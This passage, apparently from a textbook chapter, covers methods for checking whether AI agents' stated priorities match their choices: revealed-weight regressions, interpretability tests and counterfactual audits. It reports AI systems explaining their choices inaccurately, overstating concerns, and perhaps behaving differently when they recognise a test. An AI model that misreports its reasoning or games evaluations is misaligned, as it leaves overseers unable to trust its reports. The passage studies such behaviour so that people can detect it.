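A solver's calculations are equally easy to check, but a language model that translates requests for the solver can describe the solver's settings misleadingly, as ParetoChat did. A language model that chooses without a solver has no formula to check. None of its billions of internal numbers is labelled as the price of CO2, so researchers have to estimate from its behaviour how much weight it gives each objective.

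### Estimating weights from choices

Revealed weights are the weights that best account for an agent's actual choices. To estimate them, a researcher gives the agent many pairs of options, records which one it picks, and fits a logistic regression, which Boresta and colleagues' emergency-department choices also required. Suppose the best fit for pairs of routes shows no tendency to pick the first option, and has coefficients of 0.4 per euro, 4 per unit of the incident rate and 0.2 per kilogram of CO2. Dividing the last two by 0.4 gives prices of 10 euros per unit of the incident rate and 50 cents per kilogram of CO2, which match the agent's report. If the agent had reported a CO2 price of 2 euros, it would have overstated its concern for emissions fourfold.

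The overall size of the coefficients shows how consistently the agent chooses. Route B is 4 euros better than C at these prices. The regression multiplies that by 0.4 and converts the result, 1.6, into an 83% chance that the agent picks B. If all three coefficients were twice as large, the prices would stay the same, but the agent would pick B 96% of the time.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used this method on hotel bookings. They combined seven features, including the view, the floor and the price, into 480 possible rooms, paired the rooms at random, and had language models choose a room for a user from each of the 240 pairs. The fitted coefficients show how much more each model would pay for a harbour view or a refundable booking. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made economic sense.

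The regression explained little of the behaviour of several smaller models. They tended to choose the first room whatever its features, and some fits implied that they preferred higher prices. Reusens and colleagues left these models out of the main analysis. An analyst should check for these problems before comparing any fitted weight with a model's report.

The weights also depended on the prompt. The models spent more on extras when the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, and less when the user was a student on a tight budget. That is sensible for a travel assistant, but it means weights estimated under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

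A single answer doesn't show how close a decision was, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of each answer, either estimated by asking the same question repeatedly or, where the provider allows it, taken directly from the model. The options also have to vary enough to separate the objectives. If the cheapest route always has the lowest emissions, a regression can't show whether the agent chose it for its price or its CO2.

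### Can language models state the weights they act on?

A model's account of its priorities may match its choices simply because both reflect common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models random priorities. They invented 100 buyers, each shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for an apartment. Each buyer had hidden weights on five attributes, drawn at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

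The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each buyer, without showing them the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each buyer, and a logistic regression estimated the weights they were using. The estimates correlated with the buyers' hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

In separate sessions, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. For versions of the models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

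Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights by showing them the correct ones for half of the buyers, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new buyers. The models had seen no example choices for these buyers, so they had to rely on their own ideas of what each buyer would like.

| Correlation of reported with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
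|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for 29% of the variation in its trained weights at first and 55% after it was trained to report such weights. Even after that training, a report could be badly wrong about any one weight.

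Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, whose internal workings are open to inspection, and tracked its reports during training. They trained the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters, only to make choices, not to report on them. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only about 0.25. With more of this training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

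So a model can act on new priorities well before it can describe them. If a delivery firm trained an agent on its dispatchers' past decisions, the agent might choose routes just as they did but still explain those choices inaccurately. In these experiments, the accuracy of the model's reports lagged behind its choices early in training. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain the negative correlations. In a single test, letting the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering kept its reports comparatively accurate throughout training.

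### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the model that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier than the model that reported them poorly. They suspect that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only information that arrives early enough. Their test on a 14-billion-parameter version supports this, because the model reported poorly when they trained all 40 layers but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

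They then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair learned the same buyer's preferences and chose equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. For every model, the researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

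This suggests that the faithful models used some of the same components to choose and to report, which is what grounding requires. The test also works without anyone reading the reports. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't settle whether a particular model is faithful. A high score is good evidence of faithfulness, while a low score proves little. A firm that rents its model through a developer's website can't run the test because it has no access to the model's internals.

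### Stated costs and actual decisions in medicine

In those experiments, the attributes of each option were certain. Doctors choose without knowing whether the patient is ill, so they have to weigh one kind of mistake against another. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models cases involving possible heart disease or diabetes, childhood fever, and infant crying. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill.

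The researchers assumed that a model picks the action with the lowest expected cost, apart from some random variation:

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{\text{missed illness}} \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}$$

The researchers fitted the three costs to each model's decisions and also asked the model to state them. Suppose the fitted costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.3 for deferring, but the model states 10 for a missed illness. For a patient with a 5% chance of being ill, ruling out the illness has an expected cost of 0.2 under the fitted costs and 0.5 under the stated ones. Deferring costs 0.3, so the model rules out the illness even though its stated costs imply that it should defer.

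The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability estimate in the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
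| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions, so the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions worse than chance. Asking about a specific patient instead of the illness in general didn't reliably improve the match, which ranged from 28% to 60%. All the models overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. But they had only three costs to adjust, which left little room for overfitting.

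Supplying the probability made the models more consistent. It also made them defer less, so the fitted costs changed as if deferring had become more costly, although the prompt didn't mention costs. Trade-off reports could also change decisions, because an agent that writes out the figures before it chooses may weigh them differently from one that chooses first and explains afterwards. A firm should therefore test its agent with the procedure it will use in practice.

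Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often undershot or overshot the target. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. A CO2 price in an agent's instructions therefore doesn't prove that the agent applies it, even if the agent's report repeats the price exactly.

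### When the agent names its main reason

Many reports give no weights and name only a main reason, such as "I chose B for safety". Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such statements in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, using choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Four models, including GPT-5-mini, picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

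A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models' choices were far from random. But the models named the attribute with the most influence in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because either of the top two attributes is a reasonable answer when their influence is almost equal. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, and 11% in the quarter where the leading attribute was clearest.

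To find out which was right, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the regression and the model's explanation disagreed, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one given in the explanation changed it in 36.0%. The attribute in the explanation often did matter, but the regression was a better guide to what affected the choice.

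Reasoning before answering helped most of the models. For software choices, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the regression rose from 62% to 77%. Ministral's fell from 50% to 43%, though its reasoning version is a separately trained model.

### When something else on the page decides

Unlike a list of four relevant attributes, a web page also contains things that should not affect the choice. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of shopping, travel and housing sites and had four agents carry out 14 tasks on them. Some instructions included a value, such as frugality or respect for tradition, or a concrete preference, such as vegan food. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each step, and the researchers compared that reasoning with what the agents did in 427 completed runs.

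The instructions did influence the agents, but their actions didn't always follow their reasoning. When buying headphones for a frugal user, they consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and called it frugal, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. An agent choosing a café for a user who valued tradition wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established places, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

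Searches were also much shorter when discount and bestseller badges appeared. When the instructions included a value, GPT-4o took an average of 5.86 steps without badges and 2.60 with them, and Claude Opus 4 took 6.36 and 3.40. The badges appeared in only six of the tasks, so some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for task type. Runs that honoured the user's value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it.

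A manager reading only the agent's reasoning would probably accept "this pair is discounted, which suits a frugal user". A table with the price of every comparable pair would expose the mistake immediately. This is a practical advantage of reporting each option's results instead of listing reasons.

### Have newer models improved?

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the medical study used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside six smaller models.

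Researchers asked each model to predict how often it would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared its predictions with its measured behaviour. Across nine sets of tests, the correlation was 0.04 when the model was given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it was given the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models therefore seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant rather than themselves.

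The larger, newer models did no better on the tests that allowed a comparison, although the results don't rule out a small improvement. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

A trade-off report usually explains a particular choice when the agent has the figures in view, which may be easier than predicting its own behaviour across many situations. The findings apply most directly when managers ask an agent for assurances, such as whether it would ever accept a dangerous route to save money. If the agent says it would not, that answer is very weak evidence of how it would behave.

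Choices in a simple test may not reveal an agent's working priorities either. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They first gave the models short tasks that economists use to measure concern for other people or the environment. The models then played games of up to five rounds in which a model's own earnings, its partner's earnings and the environment could conflict.

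In the short tasks, the models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own. In all three games, they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight, and they gave environmental outcomes less weight than in the short tasks. Weights fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others. But when the models were instructed to care only about the environment, their average fitted weight on it (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.88 and 0.99 in two games and only 0.42 in the third, a shared-resource game. A delivery firm should therefore estimate its agent's weights from realistic routing decisions, not from a questionnaire.

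### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure accuracy in different ways. Suppose an agent's actual weights on cost, incidents and CO2 are 100, 60 and 10, and it reports 100, 60 and 40. The two lists have a correlation of 0.97, which would compare very well with the results of Plunkett and colleagues. But the report overstates the CO2 weight by a factor of four. That is the difference between 50 cents and 2 euros a kilogram, which is enough to change the choice between routes B and C. The medical study would penalise this error because it checks what the stated costs imply for each decision.

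Training also matters, mainly because it can teach models to report their preferences. Plunkett and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported preferences created by training only slightly better than those it already had, and that training it to report improved both. They tested only choices between options with listed attributes, so their result may not extend to other tasks. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that training models on records of their own behaviour improved only narrow kinds of prediction. The training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

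Most of the fitted weights also depend on the assumption that choices follow a weighted sum. Suppose an agent follows the rule "spend at most 50 euros, and within that emit as little CO2 as possible", and reports it accurately. A regression on its choices would still produce a price for CO2, and an analyst might conclude that the report was false. Atkinson and colleagues compared only models whose choices closely fitted a weighted sum, and Freedman and Toni got similar results with two other ways of modelling the choices. Abels and colleagues also allow for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random choices. Otherwise, an agent that fails to think ahead can look selfish.

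An analyst can tell a false report from a badly fitted regression by comparing how well each predicts new decisions. If the fitted weights predict 95% of them and the stated weights predict 60%, the report is probably wrong. If the rule in the report predicts better than the fitted weights, the regression is wrong. If neither predicts well, the agent may be using a rule that nobody has thought of, or no stable rule.

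### Changing one figure

A firm can test an agent without access to its internals by changing a figure and seeing whether the choice moves as the report implies. Suppose a language-model agent reports prices of 10 euros per unit of the incident rate and 50 cents per kilogram of CO2, and it has chosen route B. These prices make clear predictions:

| Change to the figures | New totals (euros) | Predicted choice |
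|---|---|---|
| A's cost falls from 40 to 36 euros | A 62, B 63, C 67 | A |
| C's emissions fall from 6 to 1 kg | A 66, B 63, C 64.50 | B |
| The routes appear in a different order | A 66, B 63, C 67 | B |

If the agent switches to C after the second change, it's giving CO2 more weight than it reports. With the other weights as stated, C wins only when a kilogram of CO2 is valued at more than 67 cents. If the choice changes when only the order of the routes does, a route's position in the list is affecting the decision, and the report omits that effect.

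Each version needs a fresh session so that the agent can't see its earlier explanation and try to match it. It also needs repeated runs, because language models can give different answers to the same question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar test to judge claims that an edit to a prompt changes a model's behaviour. It counts a claim as true if the edit shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift is 15 points or less. By that standard, if the agent picked route A in 2 of 20 runs before its price fell and in 14 of 20 afterwards, the price clearly mattered, but a rise from 2 runs to 4 would be too small to count.

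The agent's choice should match the prediction, even when the prediction is that the choice won't change. Route B's biggest advantage over route D is that it costs 12 euros less. If D cost the same as B, B would still be 1.50 euros ahead overall, so a faithful agent would still choose B even though cost was its main reason. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For some of them, changing the features they rated most important didn't necessarily change the answer.

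### Checking the log

The firm can run a broader check on a log of past decisions. For each decision, it recalculates every option's total at the prices in the agent's report, then counts how often the chosen route had the lowest total. Suppose the chosen route had the lowest total in 620 of 1,000 decisions but was the cheapest route in 900. The agent is then mostly minimising cost, whatever it reports about incidents and CO2.

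Many logged decisions don't help test the report because one route is best under any reasonable weights. The useful ones are those where the reported trade-offs and a simpler rule favour different routes. If there are too few of these, the firm can replay old decisions with altered figures. The altered versions need to look like ordinary work, because Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule out that some models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

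The firm can also show the logged choices to a second language model and ask it to estimate the weights. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model given a record of another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28) than the other model predicted its own (0.19). If the second model's estimates match the choices as well as the agent's own reports do, the reports add no information beyond the logged choices.

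### Faithful but incomplete

An agent can pass all of these checks and still give a manager too little information. If it has no figures for the noise outside the hospital, noise does not influence its choice, so it can faithfully leave noise out of its reasons. A regression on its past choices would not reveal that noise matters either.

The report will also omit options the agent never considered. If the agent never looked for a foot courier, an accurate account of how it chose among four vans will not mention one. Even among the options it did consider, the agent can choose comparisons that leave out the route that would show a weight to be wrong. The firm needs a list of objectives and options from someone other than the agent, such as the drivers who use the roads. The firm can then add a missing option to an old decision and see whether the agent would have chosen it.
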